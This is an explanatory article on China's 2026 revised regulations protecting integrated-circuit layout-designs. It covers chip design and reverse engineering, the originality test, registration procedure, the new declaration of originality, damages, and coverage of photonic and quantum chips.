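# China's 2026 Regulations on Copied Chip Designs

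## What is a chip layout, and what does the law protect in it?

An integrated circuit, or chip, is a set of electronic components and the connections between them, built in or on one piece of semiconductor material, usually silicon. Its layout-design (layout for short) is the three-dimensional arrangement of those components and connections, including where each transistor sits and how metal strips connect it to others. In China, a company that registers a layout with the China National Intellectual Property Administration (CNIPA) obtains an exclusive right, which lets it stop others from reproducing the layout or exploiting it commercially.

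China protects chip layouts under the State Council's *集成电路布图设计保护条例* (Regulations on the Protection of Layout-Designs of Integrated Circuits, 2026). The State Council is the country's cabinet. The first version of the regulations dates from 2001, and the revised one has been in force since 15 October 2026. China Daily's *China Strengthens IP Protection on Integrated Circuit Layout Design* (2026) likens a layout to a chip's "blueprint". Unlike a house's blueprint, however, a chip's layout is part of the finished product, because the factory prints it into the silicon, shape by shape. This matters a great deal for copying, since anyone who buys the chip also gets a copy of the layout, if they have the means to see it.

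### From specification to silicon

Chip design begins well before anyone draws a layout. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kondojjala, 2026), a guide to chip-design software, describes the process from the first plan to the factory. A team first decides what the chip must do, how fast it must run, and how much power and area it may use. Engineers then describe its behaviour in code, specifying which data move where on each tick of the chip's clock. In most large modern chips, only about 20 to 30 per cent of this code is new in-house work. The rest is reused or licensed blocks, such as processor cores from Arm. Checking that the design works as intended can take up to 70 per cent of the project's effort.

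Software then translates the code into a netlist, a list of logic gates (small circuits that each perform one logical operation) and the connections between them. The netlist records that gate A feeds gate B, for example, but not where either gate sits on the chip.

The circuit gets its shape in the next stage, physical design. One program assigns every gate a position on the chip and another draws the wires. Engineers rarely draw the gates themselves, and instead take them from a standard cell library, a catalogue of small ready-drawn circuits that usually comes from the foundry, the company that will manufacture the chip. Much of any layout therefore consists of pieces that its owner did not create, so applying the law requires identifying which parts are original.

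The result is saved in a file, most often in GDSII, a format that dates from 1978. The file describes geometric shapes, sorted by layer. A shape in one layer may be the gate of a transistor, which switches the transistor on and off. Shapes in other layers may be strips of metal wiring or vias, the small vertical connections between layers. A cheap phone chip has about 10 layers of metal above the transistors, and a high-performance AI processor has up to 19. The lowest metal layers carry signals over short distances between neighbouring gates, and the thick top layers distribute power and the clock signal.

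The foundry adjusts the patterns in this file to compensate for optical distortion, then makes a set of masks, the stencils through which light prints each layer onto a silicon wafer. The first chips typically come back after 8 to 12 weeks. They often have faults, and fixing these can require new masks. A complete set for an advanced chip costs tens of millions of dollars.

### Copying a finished chip

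Reverse engineering follows this sequence backwards, taking a finished chip apart to learn how it is designed. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 research publications, divides the work into five stages.

1. A technician removes the package, usually with acid if it is plastic, and then strips the chip one layer at a time by etching, polishing or bombarding it with ions. It often pays to sacrifice one chip first and cut straight through it, because the cross-section reveals what each layer consists of and how thick it is.
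2. A scanning electron microscope photographs each exposed layer. Its field of view is tiny, so the job can require up to 1,000 separate images, according to Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues (2026), in *CRESS*, a study of attacks on hardware.
3. Software stitches the images into one mosaic per layer and stacks the mosaics in order.
4. Image-recognition programs pick out the wires, vias and transistors.
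5. Other programs trace the connections and identify the gates, which yields a netlist.

A copier can stop once the wiring and components have become shapes in a layout file. That file contains what a mask-maker needs, so the copier could in principle have the same chip made without understanding it. Going on to the netlist allows an engineer to work out what the circuit does and perhaps design a different layout for it. The law treats this analysis very differently from copying the layout. A copier can also obtain the layout file from an employee or a supplier, without using a microscope.

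WIPO's *Patent Expert Issues*, a guide from the United Nations agency for intellectual property, puts the cost of copying a layout at "a fraction" of the cost of creating one. Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* reports an estimate by the consultancy International Business Strategies for a fairly large chip on 2-nanometre technology, one of the most advanced generations of manufacturing. The total includes about $314 million for software and about $154 million for verification. A copier starts from a circuit that somebody else has already debugged and so avoids much of the verification cost, and an exact copy could also run the original's software.

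How small the fraction is depends on the chip. WIPO describes copying as photographing each layer and making masks from the photographs, which sounds much easier than the process Karadağ and colleagues document. They report that the preparation and imaging equipment costs millions of dollars, and they consider manual correction of the software's output unavoidable. The published work mostly covers chips of the 180- to 28-nanometre generations, which manufacturers introduced between 1999 and 2010. Four publications cover the later generations that use fin-shaped transistors, and none covers the newest transistor type. A copier also needs a factory whose process suits the copied shapes, because each foundry has its own rules for the width and spacing of wires.

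Published research is an imperfect guide to what a well-funded private laboratory can do, and about half of the relevant papers omit the chip generation studied. Still, copying seems to make the most economic sense for older and simpler chips, and the least for the flagship processors that cost the most to design.

### Why layouts have a right of their own

None of the existing branches of intellectual property law protects what copiers take from a layout, so legislators wrote separate rules for layouts.

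China's Patent Law, in the NPC Standing Committee's *Decision on Amending the Patent Law* (2020), requires an invention to be new and to show "prominent substantive features" and "obvious progress" over what the public already knew. Most layouts fail that test because, as WIPO notes, arranging millions of known components so that they fit, keep time and do not overheat usually involves no inventive step, even though it takes a great deal of skilled labour. A company can patent a clever circuit inside the chip, but that patent does not cover the months of work spent placing everything else.

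Copyright also fits badly, because it protects expression, and engineering requirements largely dictate how a layout looks. IP India's *Sui Generis Nature of Protection*, a note from the Indian intellectual property office, adds that layouts frequently arrange standard components, so they need a more specialised test of distinctiveness than copyright offers. Design rights do not help either, because they cover the outward appearance of products, and buyers do not choose chips for how the wiring looks.

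The remaining option is to keep the layout secret. Trade secrets in China fall mainly under the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, according to a commentary on Mondaq, a legal publishing site. Trade secret law can protect the layout file on a company's servers, and it gives the company a claim against an employee who leaks the file. The protection is much weaker once the chip is on sale, because a rival can buy one and examine it under a microscope.

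The layout right fills this gap by protecting the arrangement against copying, even after the chip has reached the market. The United States passed the first such law in 1984. A treaty followed in Washington in 1989. It never entered into force, but the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS) incorporated most of its substance. The four rights compare as follows in China.

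| Right | What it protects | How an owner gets it | How long it lasts | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout right | The arrangement of a chip's components and connections | Registration with CNIPA | 10 years from filing or first commercial exploitation, and never beyond 15 years from creation | Ideas and functions; layouts that others create independently |
| Patent for an invention | A new technical solution for a product or process | Application, then examination of novelty and inventiveness | 20 years from filing | Solutions outside the patent's claims |
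| Copyright | Original expression, such as text, drawings or software code | Automatically, on creation | Generally the author's life plus 50 years | Ideas and functions; works that others create independently |
| Trade secret | Valuable information that its holder keeps confidential | By keeping it secret | As long as the secret holds | Independent discovery; analysis of a product bought on the open market |

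Article 42 of the Patent Law sets the patent term (English text in China Daily, 2020). The rights can overlap. A careful company may at the same time patent the new circuit, rely on copyright for the software, keep the design files secret and register the layout.

### What the Chinese right covers

The definitions in Article 3 of the Regulations closely follow those of the Washington treaty. An integrated circuit is an intermediate or final product that performs an electronic function and combines at least two components, and some or all of their connections, in or on a semiconductor base. At least one component must be active, which in practice means that it can switch or amplify a current, as a transistor does. A layout is the three-dimensional configuration of such components and connections, or the same configuration "prepared for" making a chip.

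Under this definition, two components and a wire are enough to count as a layout, though they would hardly count as an original one. The definition also includes a configuration prepared for manufacture, so a layout can qualify while it is still a file, before anyone has made the chip.

The phrase "electronic function" raises a problem for newer devices that work with light or quantum states, so in 2026 the State Council added that layouts of chips with photonic, quantum and similar functions may also receive protection. CNIPA had already accepted some such layouts case by case, as Huang Yunhua, a specialist at a Chinese industrial research centre, explains in China IP News' *Insights* (2026).

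Under Article 12, a layout has no protection under the Regulations until it is registered, however original it is and however much it cost. WIPO notes that in some other countries protection begins automatically when the owner first exploits the layout commercially.

Once a layout is registered, its owner has two exclusive rights under Article 11. The first is to reproduce all of the layout or any original part of it. Reproduction includes making chips that contain the layout as well as duplicating the design file. The second is to exploit the layout commercially, which Article 3 defines as importing, selling or otherwise supplying, for commercial purposes, the layout, a chip containing it, or a product containing that chip. The owner's right therefore covers a firm's imports of phone chargers that contain a copied chip, even if the firm has never seen a chip layout. Traders who had no reason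 to know that the chip was copied have a defence.

The list in Article 11 does not include merely using a chip. A patent owner, by contrast, can stop others from using the patented product for business purposes, as well as from making, selling or importing it.

Article 7 excludes ideas, processes, operating methods and mathematical concepts from protection. If a rival examines a registered memory chip and discovers that dividing the memory into four blocks saves power, it is free to divide its own memory into four blocks. The owner can object if the rival copies the particular arrangement of transistors and wires used to carry out that idea. A layout right is therefore much narrower than a patent on the same chip would be, and a competitor with enough engineers can usually design around it.

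### How long it lasts

Protection lasts 10 years under Article 17. The period starts on the date of the application for registration or the date of first commercial exploitation anywhere in the world, whichever is earlier. Separately, protection ends 15 years after the creator completed the layout, whatever has happened in between. If F is the filing date, E the date of first exploitation and C the date of completion, the right expires on the earliest of these:

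- F + 10 years
- E + 10 years
- C + 15 years

Ten years is also the minimum that TRIPS requires, so China grants its layout owners no more time than it must.

Suppose a company first sells chips with a new layout in Germany on 1 June 2027. It applies to CNIPA on 14 April 2028, within the two years that the Regulations allow after a first sale, and CNIPA registers the layout that September. The 10-year term runs from the German sale. Article 52 excludes the starting day and ends the period on the corresponding date, so protection expires on 1 June 2037. If the company had sold nothing before filing, protection would have lasted until 14 April 2038. The company also has no right to enforce until the registration in September 2028, which leaves it less than nine years of protection in practice.

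The 15-year limit makes a difference only if the owner neither files nor sells for more than five years after completing the layout. If the same company had left its design unsold and first applied on 14 January 2035, a full term would have run into 2045, but the limit would have ended protection on 14 January 2042, after seven years.

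## What did China change in 2026, and why?

The State Council's *Regulations on the Protection of Layout-Designs of Integrated Circuits* (2001) took effect on 1 October 2001, and the government did not systematically revise them for 25 years. CNIPA released a draft revision on 26 December 2024 and invited comments until 9 February 2025. National Law Review, an American legal news site, published a translation of the draft beside the 2001 text.

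On 16 May 2026, fifteen months after the comment period closed, CNIPA published the government's annual work plan for intellectual property, the *2026年知识产权强国建设推进计划* (2026) (Plan for Building a Strong Intellectual Property Nation). The plan contains 106 tasks, according to National Law Review's *China's National Intellectual Property Administration Publishes 2026 Plan* (2026). The first was for CNIPA and the Ministry of Justice to speed up the revision of the layout Regulations and of the Trademark Law.

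The State Council adopted the new text at an executive meeting on 10 July 2026, Premier Li Qiang signed it as Decree No. 842 on 23 July, and the government published it on 3 August. The regulations took effect on 15 October, so companies had a little over ten weeks to prepare.

### The main changes

China IP Law Update's *China's Revised Circuit Layout Design Regulations Cover Photonic and Quantum Integrated Circuits* (2026) goes through six of the changes article by article. The list below includes those six and a few others from the text of the regulations.

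| Subject | 2001 Regulations | 2026 Regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Photonic and quantum chips | Not mentioned | Layouts may receive protection |
| Honest filing | No rule | Applications must rest on genuine creative work |
| Declaration of originality | Not required | Required with every application |
| Revocation | CNIPA acts on its own initiative | Anyone may also request it |
| Damages | Owner's loss or infringer's gain | Also a multiple of the licence fee; up to five times the amount for wilful and serious infringement |
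| Missed deadlines | No rule | Parties may ask CNIPA to restore most lost rights |
| Licences | Written contract | Written contract, filed with CNIPA within three months |
| Pledges to lenders | No rule | Both sides register the pledge with CNIPA |
| Companies' own designers | No rule | Reasonable rewards and remuneration |
| Discrimination by other countries | No rule | China may take corresponding measures |

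Several of these changes were not in the December 2024 draft. The draft still defined an integrated circuit as a "semiconductor integrated circuit" and had no provision on photonic or quantum chips. In *Major Revisions to China's Protection System for Layout-Designs of Integrated Circuits*, Huang (2026) calls the provision later added on these chips the most important part of the revision. The rule on genuine creative work was also added after the draft, which did contain a general duty of good faith. Article 53, which allows China to respond to any country that discriminates against it in layout protection, is new since the draft too. Article 9, which forbids owners to abuse their rights, adds harm to "national interests" to the draft's list of harms.

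The final regulations dropped other provisions from the draft, most notably those on local administration. Under the draft, provincial intellectual property departments would have managed layout rights in their own territory. They could also have mediated disputes at the parties' request, for example over who owns a layout or what a company owes the person who designed it. Local departments would have helped promote the use of layouts. The final Articles 8 and 10 give management and promotion to the national authority, which is to work with "relevant departments" on promotion. The final text omits the article on provincial mediation.

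The cut mainly affects people with smaller disputes, such as an engineer seeking a bonus, who could have gone to an office in the provincial capital under the draft. It matters less for copying, because even the draft left infringement complaints to CNIPA and the courts. Officials did not explain the cut when they presented the new rules.

### The official reasons

On the same day as the decree, CNIPA (2026) published answers by Ministry of Justice and CNIPA officials to reporters' questions about the revision. The officials said the 2001 Regulations had played a positive role, but chip technology and the chip industry had developed rapidly since then, and the rules needed to meet practical needs better.

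They also described three aims. The first was to carry out the Communist Party leadership's decisions on strengthening legal protection for intellectual property. The second was to fix "current salient problems" and write into the Regulations practices that had proved effective. The third was to make the rules consistent with other laws and with treaties.

The officials did not say what the salient problems were. Commentaries that CNIPA and its newspaper published in August are more specific, but they all praise the revision. They are therefore better evidence of the government's case for the revision than of how well the old rules worked.

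One problem was that the 2001 Regulations did not require applicants to say which parts of a layout were original, which left the boundaries of the right unclear. In *China Strengthens Protection and Utilization of Layout-Designs of Integrated Circuits*, Li (2026) argues that the new declaration of original parts will help stop owners from stretching their claims once a dispute begins. Li also mentions that an owner could use vague boundaries to draw others into infringement and then sue them.

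Another problem was the procedure for removing bad registrations. Cui (2026) explains in *Latest Developments in China's Protection System for Layout-Designs of Integrated Circuits* that only CNIPA could start a revocation. Outsiders, including companies facing a dubious registration, could only suggest one.

Officials wanted to turn existing practice into rules, including CNIPA's earlier case-by-case acceptance of photonic and quantum layouts. Huang reports that applications for these layouts began to rise in 2022 and became numerous after 2024, and warns that without a clear rule CNIPA and the courts could have applied different standards. The changes to damages are an example of the third aim, since Cui notes that the methods of calculating damages, including the multiple of a licence fee, follow the Patent Law.

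Neither the officials nor these commentators gave figures for fraudulent applications or copying. The officials listed the ban on false filings first among the changes to the application procedure, which suggests they considered such filings a real problem, but it is hard to tell from the published explanations how large the problem was.

### The industrial setting

The officials did not mention the United States in their answers; journalists added that context. Chen (2026), in *China tightens chip layout design protection to strengthen domestic semiconductor innovation*, places the revision amid "ongoing US technology restrictions". AsiaOne's *China steps up protection for chip designs in revised regulations* (2026) reports that successive restrictions limited China's access to advanced chip-design software and manufacturing equipment, and that the Chinese industry responded by speeding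 up work on domestic alternatives.

The United States has been open about its aims. *Slaying Self-Reliance*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, notes that the controls the US Commerce Department issued on 2 December 2024 were meant to "impair" China's production or development of advanced chips. The controls mainly targeted Beijing's campaign for an "independent and controllable" chip industry.

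CNIPA released its draft 24 days later. The draft was probably not a reply, because officials can hardly have written and cleared a 52-article text in that time. China's ambitions for the industry are also much older than the current controls. ip fray's *China's revised chip layout rules bring a patent-style revocation route* traces them to a June 2014 outline in which the government already described integrated circuits as strategic and foundational for the economy and national security.

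AI has added to the demand for Chinese chips. According to PC Gamer's *China has reportedly told its data center operators*, the government has told data-centre operators to buy more than half of their chips from domestic manufacturers. Huang connects the revision to the 15th Five-Year Plan, the government's current economic programme, which calls for better high-end chips and for strategic work on AI and quantum technology.

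A stronger right against copying chip layouts does not give Chinese companies the design software or factory equipment that the United States withholds. The advanced processors that AI companies most want are also among the hardest chips to copy from a finished product, so the right may matter less for them.

A more plausible, indirect connection is that as Chinese companies design more of their own chips, they have more to lose when other Chinese companies copy their designs, and more reason to want a right they can enforce at home. According to ip fray, announced layout registrations rose 11.8 per cent in 2024, which fits this explanation. But that increase came under the old rules, so companies evidently found those worth using too.

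AsiaOne and USITO's *China Revises Regulations on the Protection of Layout Designs of Integrated Circuits* (2026) both say that the layout rules do not amount to export controls, although some reports present the revision as part of an effort to keep Chinese technology in the country. USITO, which represents American technology companies in China, found no new export controls, technology transfer requirements or limits on market access in the decree. The closest provision is a sentence in Article 35 that requires a Chinese owner who transfers a layout right to a foreigner to follow the procedures in other laws. AsiaOne also mentions a Financial Times report from July 2026 that policymakers were considering limits on the overseas production of advanced chips based on Chinese designs, but those proposals are separate from the revision.

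### Is it a crackdown on copycat chips?

The revised Regulations do not require chip makers in China to design everything themselves. A reader could reasonably conclude that they do, with punishment for those who don't, from the headline of an article on the technology site Tom's Hardware, *China cracks down on copycat chip designs with new regulations and penalties* (Shilov, 2026). The rest of the headline refers to guidelines that "enforce originality and independent development".

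Under Article 6, the right covers a layout only if it is original, meaning that it is its creator's own intellectual work and was not a conventional design when the creator made it. The Regulations don't prohibit a company from selling a chip with an entirely conventional layout, but the company cannot register that layout or use this right to stop others from making the same chip.

Article 37 allows engineers to copy a protected layout to analyse it, and to create an original layout using what they learn. Independent creation is a defence for a company whose layout matches somebody else's. The State Council kept these exceptions almost word for word from the 2001 Regulations.

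Under Article 44, an infringer must stop infringing and compensate the owner. The 2026 Regulations newly allow a court to multiply that compensation when the infringement is wilful and serious. CNIPA can order an infringer to stop, and can confiscate and destroy infringing goods, but it already had these powers under the 2001 Regulations. The new text contains no fine or prison sentence for copying a layout. Its provision on criminal liability concerns officials who abuse their positions.

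The first task in the May 2026 plan was a drafting job for the layout officials. The plan also includes campaigns in which the authorities look for offenders, such as "Sword Net 2026" against online copyright piracy. But under Article 45, the owner of a layout or another interested party has to start the process by suing or asking CNIPA to act. If they don't notice the copy, or decide that a lawsuit isn't worth the cost, the Regulations don't provide for anyone else to step in.

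The Regulations do not protect unregistered layouts from copying. For many older chips it is too late to register, because CNIPA cannot restore the two-year filing deadline once it has passed. When the new rules took effect, they therefore permanently excluded any chip that had gone on sale before mid-October 2024 without an application. The owner of such a chip may still have a patent or trade secret claim.

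The headline is partly true, because anyone who deliberately copies a registered layout now risks having to pay much more. But much of the revision concerns the people who register layouts, who must describe what is original, base their applications on real work, act in good faith, and expect challenges from competitors. Some of these changes help companies accused of copying, which can now ask CNIPA to revoke the registration behind the claim. Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told AsiaOne that Beijing was trying to "screen out low-quality claims", which describes these parts of the text better than "crackdown" does.

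A second press claim has less support. TechRadar's *China declares it is now the leading global chipmaking power* (2026) attributes that supposed declaration mainly to a new definition of a semiconductor. The decree contains no statement about China's rank among chip makers. The State Council did delete the words "semiconductor integrated circuit, that is" from the start of the definition, but China IP Law Update shows that the rest remains, including the semiconductor base, the active component and the electronic function. The definitions in Article 3 also apply only to terms in the Regulations, so they do not affect how anyone counts chip production.

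### What officials have yet to settle

The Regulations leave much of the practical detail to other documents. The officials promised reporters that they would revise these documents quickly, and on 3 August CNIPA opened a consultation on two of them. CNIPA's *Public Consultation on Supporting Rules and Normative Documents for the Regulations* (2026) covers draft amendments to the implementing rules and to the trial guidelines that officials use for examination and enforcement. The deadline for comments was 3 September, and USITO (2026) asked for input on both drafts.

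CNIPA does not appear to have issued a final version of either document by early December 2026. By contrast, its predecessor, the State Intellectual Property Office, issued the *Rules for Implementing the Regulations on the Protection of Layout-Designs* on 18 September 2001, 13 days before the first Regulations took effect. If those rules are still in place, applicants are now working with a new regulation and implementing rules written for the old one. Fees also depend on other documents. Article 51 only requires applicants to pay them "according to regulations", whereas the draft named the departments that would set them.

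The Regulations also have no transitional clause. Article 54 gives the starting date and nothing more, which leaves two awkward questions.

The first open question is what happens to layouts that CNIPA registered before the change. An owner who registered in 2022 did not have to file a declaration of originality, but failing to meet the declaration requirements is now a ground for revocation, which anyone may request. Read literally, this could threaten every older registration. The State Council probably did not intend that, but the text contains no exemption. The problem could last for years, because a layout whose owner applied on 14 October 2026 may be protected until 14 October 2036.

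The second question is which rules apply to earlier infringements. Under China's Legislation Law, regulations generally do not apply retroactively, except for special provisions that better protect people's rights. A company that stopped selling copied chips in 2025 therefore has a good argument that the old rules on damages still apply. If it instead sold them from June 2025 until March 2027, a court might multiply the damages only for sales from 15 October 2026 onwards, or treat the whole period as one infringement under the new rules. The Regulations do not settle which approach is right.

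## What must an applicant show to register a layout?

Only an original layout qualifies for protection, but CNIPA does not test originality before registration. It checks that the application is complete and has no evident defects. For as long as the right lasts, the applicant must be ready to defend the layout's originality if somebody asks CNIPA to revoke the registration or if the owner sues a copier.

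### The originality test

China's State Council carried the two conditions in Article 6 over from the 2001 Regulations. The layout must be its creator's own intellectual work, and it must not be a conventional design, meaning one that layout creators and chip makers generally accept as standard. An engineer who traces a rival's unusual layout fails the first condition. Working alone is not enough to meet the second if the engineer arranges a pair of transistors the way every textbook does.

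This test is easier to meet than patent law's novelty requirement. Someone else's earlier layout does not prevent registration of a later one unless the industry had already accepted the earlier layout as standard. Two companies that independently create the same unusual layout could in principle both register it, and neither could stop the other from using it, because independent creation is also a defence to infringement.

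A layout must be original on the date it is created. If it becomes the industry's standard solution five years later, it still counts as original, and its owner keeps the right.

The second paragraph of Article 6 allows a layout made up of conventional designs to qualify if the combination as a whole meets both conditions. This matters a great deal in practice because most chips consist largely of ready-drawn pieces from a foundry's catalogue. A chip built entirely from standard cells can be original, although its owner gets no right in the cells themselves. The Regulations do not specify how far a combination must depart from the usual ones.

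### From filing to registration

Article 22 lists what an applicant must submit. The 2001 implementing rules fill in the details, some of which may change once CNIPA finishes revising the rules.

- The application form names the applicant and the creator, and gives the date on which the creator completed the layout and the date of any first commercial exploitation.
- The copy or drawings show the layout on paper, at no less than 20 times the size of the chip. The applicant may add an electronic version, which has to contain all of the layout's information.
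- The declaration of originality identifies the original parts.
- Four sample chips are necessary if the layout is already on the market. The applicant must pack them so that they can stay in dry storage for at least ten years.

At the old minimum magnification of twenty times, a chip 2 millimetres square becomes a picture 4 centimetres square, and a wire half a micrometre wide becomes a line 10 micrometres wide, much thinner than a human hair. Article 23, also new, requires the copy or drawings to contain the necessary information and show the original parts clearly. An applicant who files on paper will often need to enlarge those parts far beyond the old minimum. According to Cui, most applicants already file electronically.

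Under Article 26, CNIPA will not register a layout if the application comes more than two years after the layout's first commercial exploitation anywhere in the world, and it cannot restore the deadline once it has passed. A sale counts even in a country where the company has no layout protection. Supplying the layout itself also counts, so the two years may start when a company delivers the layout file to a paying customer, before anyone has made the chip.

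Free engineering samples are a harder case because the company sends them out in the hope of an order. CNIPA's draft examination guidelines would set out how to identify the first exploitation. Until CNIPA adopts them, a cautious company will count from the earliest date an opponent could cite.

The filing date is the day CNIPA receives the documents or, for applications sent by post, the postmark date. Under the 2001 rules, CNIPA does not accept an application that is late, is not in Chinese or lacks a required document. If it accepts the application, the applicant has two months to pay the registration fee.

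Officials then carry out the preliminary examination under Article 27. They look for evident breaches of these requirements:

- the application concerns an integrated circuit and a layout as Article 3 defines them;
- it does not seek protection for an idea, process, operating method or mathematical concept;
- it rests on genuine creative work;
- the copy or drawings clearly show the original parts;
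- the declaration identifies those parts properly.

If officials find a defect, they must tell the applicant and set a period for a reply or correction. The 2001 rules set this period at two months. If the applicant does not answer in time, CNIPA treats the application as withdrawn. If the defect remains after the reply, CNIPA rejects the application. The December 2024 draft, as translated in National Law Review, provided for rejection without mentioning this chance to respond.

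A rejected applicant has three months to ask CNIPA for a review, and can go to court if the review also fails. The 2001 rules allow changes to the application during the review, but only to fix defects that officials have named. Under Article 33, applicants who miss a deadline for a good reason usually have two months after receiving CNIPA's notice to ask it to restore their rights.

If officials find no ground for rejection, CNIPA registers the layout, issues a certificate and announces the registration. Under the 2001 rules, the right takes effect from the filing date. An owner cannot sue before registration, but may afterwards have a claim over copying while the application was pending. The draft would have put the filing-date rule in the Regulations, but the final text omits it, so the point depends on the implementing rules.

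The checks in Article 27 do not include the originality test in Article 6. China IP Law Update's *CNIPA Releases Draft Amendment to the Regulations* describes layouts as rights that "are not examined substantively", and the revision has not changed this. Officials do not search earlier layouts or ask whether the industry would consider the design standard. Lack of originality is only a ground for revoking the registration later. A certificate is therefore weak evidence that a layout deserves protection, though it is good evidence of what was filed and when.

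Article 20 comes closest to an originality check at the filing stage. It requires every application to be based on genuine creative work and forbids falsification, though the Regulations define neither term. A layout copied from a rival's chip breaches this article as well as the first half of the originality test. Without a search, officials will probably notice the copying only if the file contains evidence of it, such as drawings that another applicant has already submitted.

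### The declaration of originality

Under Article 24, the declaration must identify the original areas of the layout, the design points in those areas (what is distinctive about the arrangement) and the functions they perform. An applicant who considers the layout original as a whole must explain this specifically. The draft guidelines would add instructions on how to mark the areas and word the text.

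Under Article 34, the registered copy or drawings determine which layout is protected, and the declaration "may be used to interpret" the layout's originality. In a dispute, a court would look at the copy or drawings to see what the owner registered, and at the declaration to see which parts the owner considered original.

Li Shunde of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences makes the fullest case for the new document in *The Statement-of-Originality System for Layout-Designs of Integrated Circuits* (2026). Li argues that originality was difficult and costly to determine under the old procedure, and sometimes impossible. A declaration gives officials and judges a written statement to examine, so Li expects the parties to a lawsuit to spend less on evidence and expert appraisals. Buyers, licensees and lenders should also find it easier to work out what a right covers, and owners who identify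 the original parts of their layouts at the start should face less risk of revocation.

Li weighs these savings against a "small drafting cost" for lawyers or in-house staff, but gives no figures for either. The savings are plausible for a layout that ends up in court or on the market, since somebody would otherwise have to work out its original parts later, at greater expense. But an owner who never sues, sells or borrows against a layout pays the drafting cost for little return. The work also needs an engineer who remembers why the layout looks as it does, so a law firm can't easily do it alone.

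A more serious drawback is the risk of declaring too little. Li expects the declaration to stop owners from stretching their claims, but the Regulations are less definite. Article 34 only permits the use of the declaration in interpretation, and Article 11 still protects any original part of the layout. The Regulations do not specify whether an owner who forgot to declare an original part shown in the drawings can still rely on it against a copier.

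CNIPA's draft guidelines would let an owner in revocation proceedings give up one or more of the declared parts, but generally not add or change any. The only exception would be for a marked area that plainly does not match its description. If CNIPA adopts this rule, an owner will have little chance to repair an omission at that stage.

Applicants have an obvious reason to declare too much, since an owner could drop the weak parts later and keep the rest. But a long list gives an opponent more to attack and makes it harder for a judge to see what the creator contributed. An applicant who declares the foundry's standard cells to be original may also breach the duty of good faith in Article 9. The preliminary examination will stop only the crudest exaggerations, however, because officials do not compare the declared parts with earlier designs. The precision that Li hopes for therefore depends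 mostly on how severely CNIPA and the courts treat inflated declarations once a dispute begins.

The December 2024 draft required more from applicants than the final Regulations do. Under the draft, the copy or drawings had to contain "all the information" of the layout, and the declaration had to explain why the layout was original. The State Council reduced the first requirement to "necessary information" and removed the second. CNIPA's published answers to reporters do not explain either change.

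The first change probably makes filing less risky for applicants, who may now be able to leave out layers unrelated to the original parts. The second spares them from explaining why a design is original. To do that, an applicant has to describe what is conventional, and an opponent could quote that description years later. Applicants may still have to give reasons, however, because CNIPA's draft guidelines include standards for examining how applicants explain them.

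### An invented example

Suppose a company in Suzhou designs a power-management chip, which converts a phone battery's varying voltage into steady voltages for the phone's other chips. The largest component is a power switch, a transistor that the engineers divided into 24 parallel strips so that it can carry a heavy current. Because the middle of the switch gets hottest, the engineers made the middle strips narrower, spaced them further apart, and put a temperature sensor in the gap at the centre. A program assembled the chip's digital control block from standard cells.

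The core of the company's declaration might read as follows.

| Original area | Design points | Function |
|---|---|---|
| A: power switch, upper left of the chip, transistor layer and metal layers 1 to 4 | 24 parallel strips, which become narrower and further apart towards the middle | Spreads heat evenly across the switch |
| B: gap between strips 12 and 13, transistor layer and metal layers 1 to 3 | Temperature sensor in the gap, with its two wires running beneath a grounded metal strip | Measures the hottest point and shields the signal from electrical noise |

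The company makes no claim to the control block, the contact pads or the chip as a whole.

This declaration should pass the preliminary examination, since it identifies areas, design points and functions. If a rival copies only the power switch and designs the rest itself, the company can sue over the switch alone, because the right extends to any original part. The company can also show the court a dated description of the switch from before the dispute. It would still have to prove separately that the switch is original.

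But the declaration also leaves the company with fewer options later. If another rival copies the arrangement of the control block, the company will struggle to persuade a judge that this part was original too, because its own declaration left it out. The company has also put the idea behind the switch in writing. Article 7 leaves ideas free for anyone to use, so a competitor who learns of it may build a switch with narrow middle strips in an arrangement of its own. And if chip makers were already routinely placing sensors and their wiring in this way, the company's claim to area B will fail, although its claim to area A may still succeed.

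If the company first sells the chip to a phone maker in Vietnam on 18 October 2027, it has until 18 October 2029 to apply in China. If it applies before the sale, it needs no sample chips and, under the 2001 rules, it can keep part of its drawings secret.

### Who may see the drawings

Once CNIPA announces a registration, Article 50 allows anyone to ask to see the register and the paper version of the copy or drawings, and to obtain a copy of the register. Nobody may view or copy the electronic version, except where courts or other state bodies need it for a lawsuit, an administrative proceeding or a similar duty.

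Cui presents these limits as an answer to applicants' fear that competitors will study their drawings, which must now show the original parts clearly. But the 2001 implementing rules already separated paper and electronic copies, and the State Council has moved that separation into the Regulations with a somewhat broader exception for state bodies. Article 48 provides for penalties if officials or patent agencies leak undisclosed parts of a layout.

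The 2001 rules give extra secrecy to layouts that have not yet been exploited commercially. The applicant may mark up to half of the layout's total area as confidential and submit those drawings in a separate envelope, which may be opened only for infringement suits or administrative proceedings. Layouts already on the market do not qualify, presumably because competitors can already examine the chip. The 2026 Regulations do not mention this allowance, so whether it survives depends on the new implementing rules.

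Owners do not want the register to give out drawings that would save a copier months of microscope work, but competitors who want to avoid infringing need to know what the right covers, preferably before they design a chip. The present compromise favours owners. Paper drawings at 20 times the size of the chip reveal little, and Article 50 does not specify whether CNIPA must print a paper version when an applicant has filed only electronically.

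Article 50 also does not say whether the public may read the declaration of originality. This is a significant gap, because a competitor of the Suzhou company would learn more from the two rows of its declaration than from a folded sheet of drawings. If declarations stay closed, Li's argument about clearer boundaries will hold for judges and for buyers to whom the owner shows the document, but not for an engineer at another company who is trying to avoid infringement. If they are open, owners will have a reason to write them as vaguely as CNIPA allows.

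### Photonic and quantum chips

A photonic chip guides light through microscopic channels called waveguides. A quantum chip stores information in qubits, devices that use quantum states. Arranging the waveguides or qubits can take a lot of work and can greatly affect performance. Huang lists both arrangements among the areas in which companies increasingly compete.

Under a new sentence in Article 3, the layouts of these chips "may" receive protection. This wording leaves CNIPA and the courts some discretion, but the Regulations do not specify how they should use it.

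The definition also requires a semiconductor base and an active component. A silicon chip that combines waveguides with transistors has both, but a chip that only guides and splits light may have no active component, and some quantum chips have a base of sapphire, which is an insulator. Such devices may qualify if the new sentence also relaxes these requirements, but they remain outside the Regulations if it only adds to the functions that a chip may perform.

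Huang leans towards the generous reading and expects the sentence to resolve future questions about how to classify devices and the materials that carry them. But the commentary does not discuss a chip without a semiconductor base. CNIPA's draft guidelines are the most likely place to find an answer, because they would adjust the criteria for what counts as a protectable layout.

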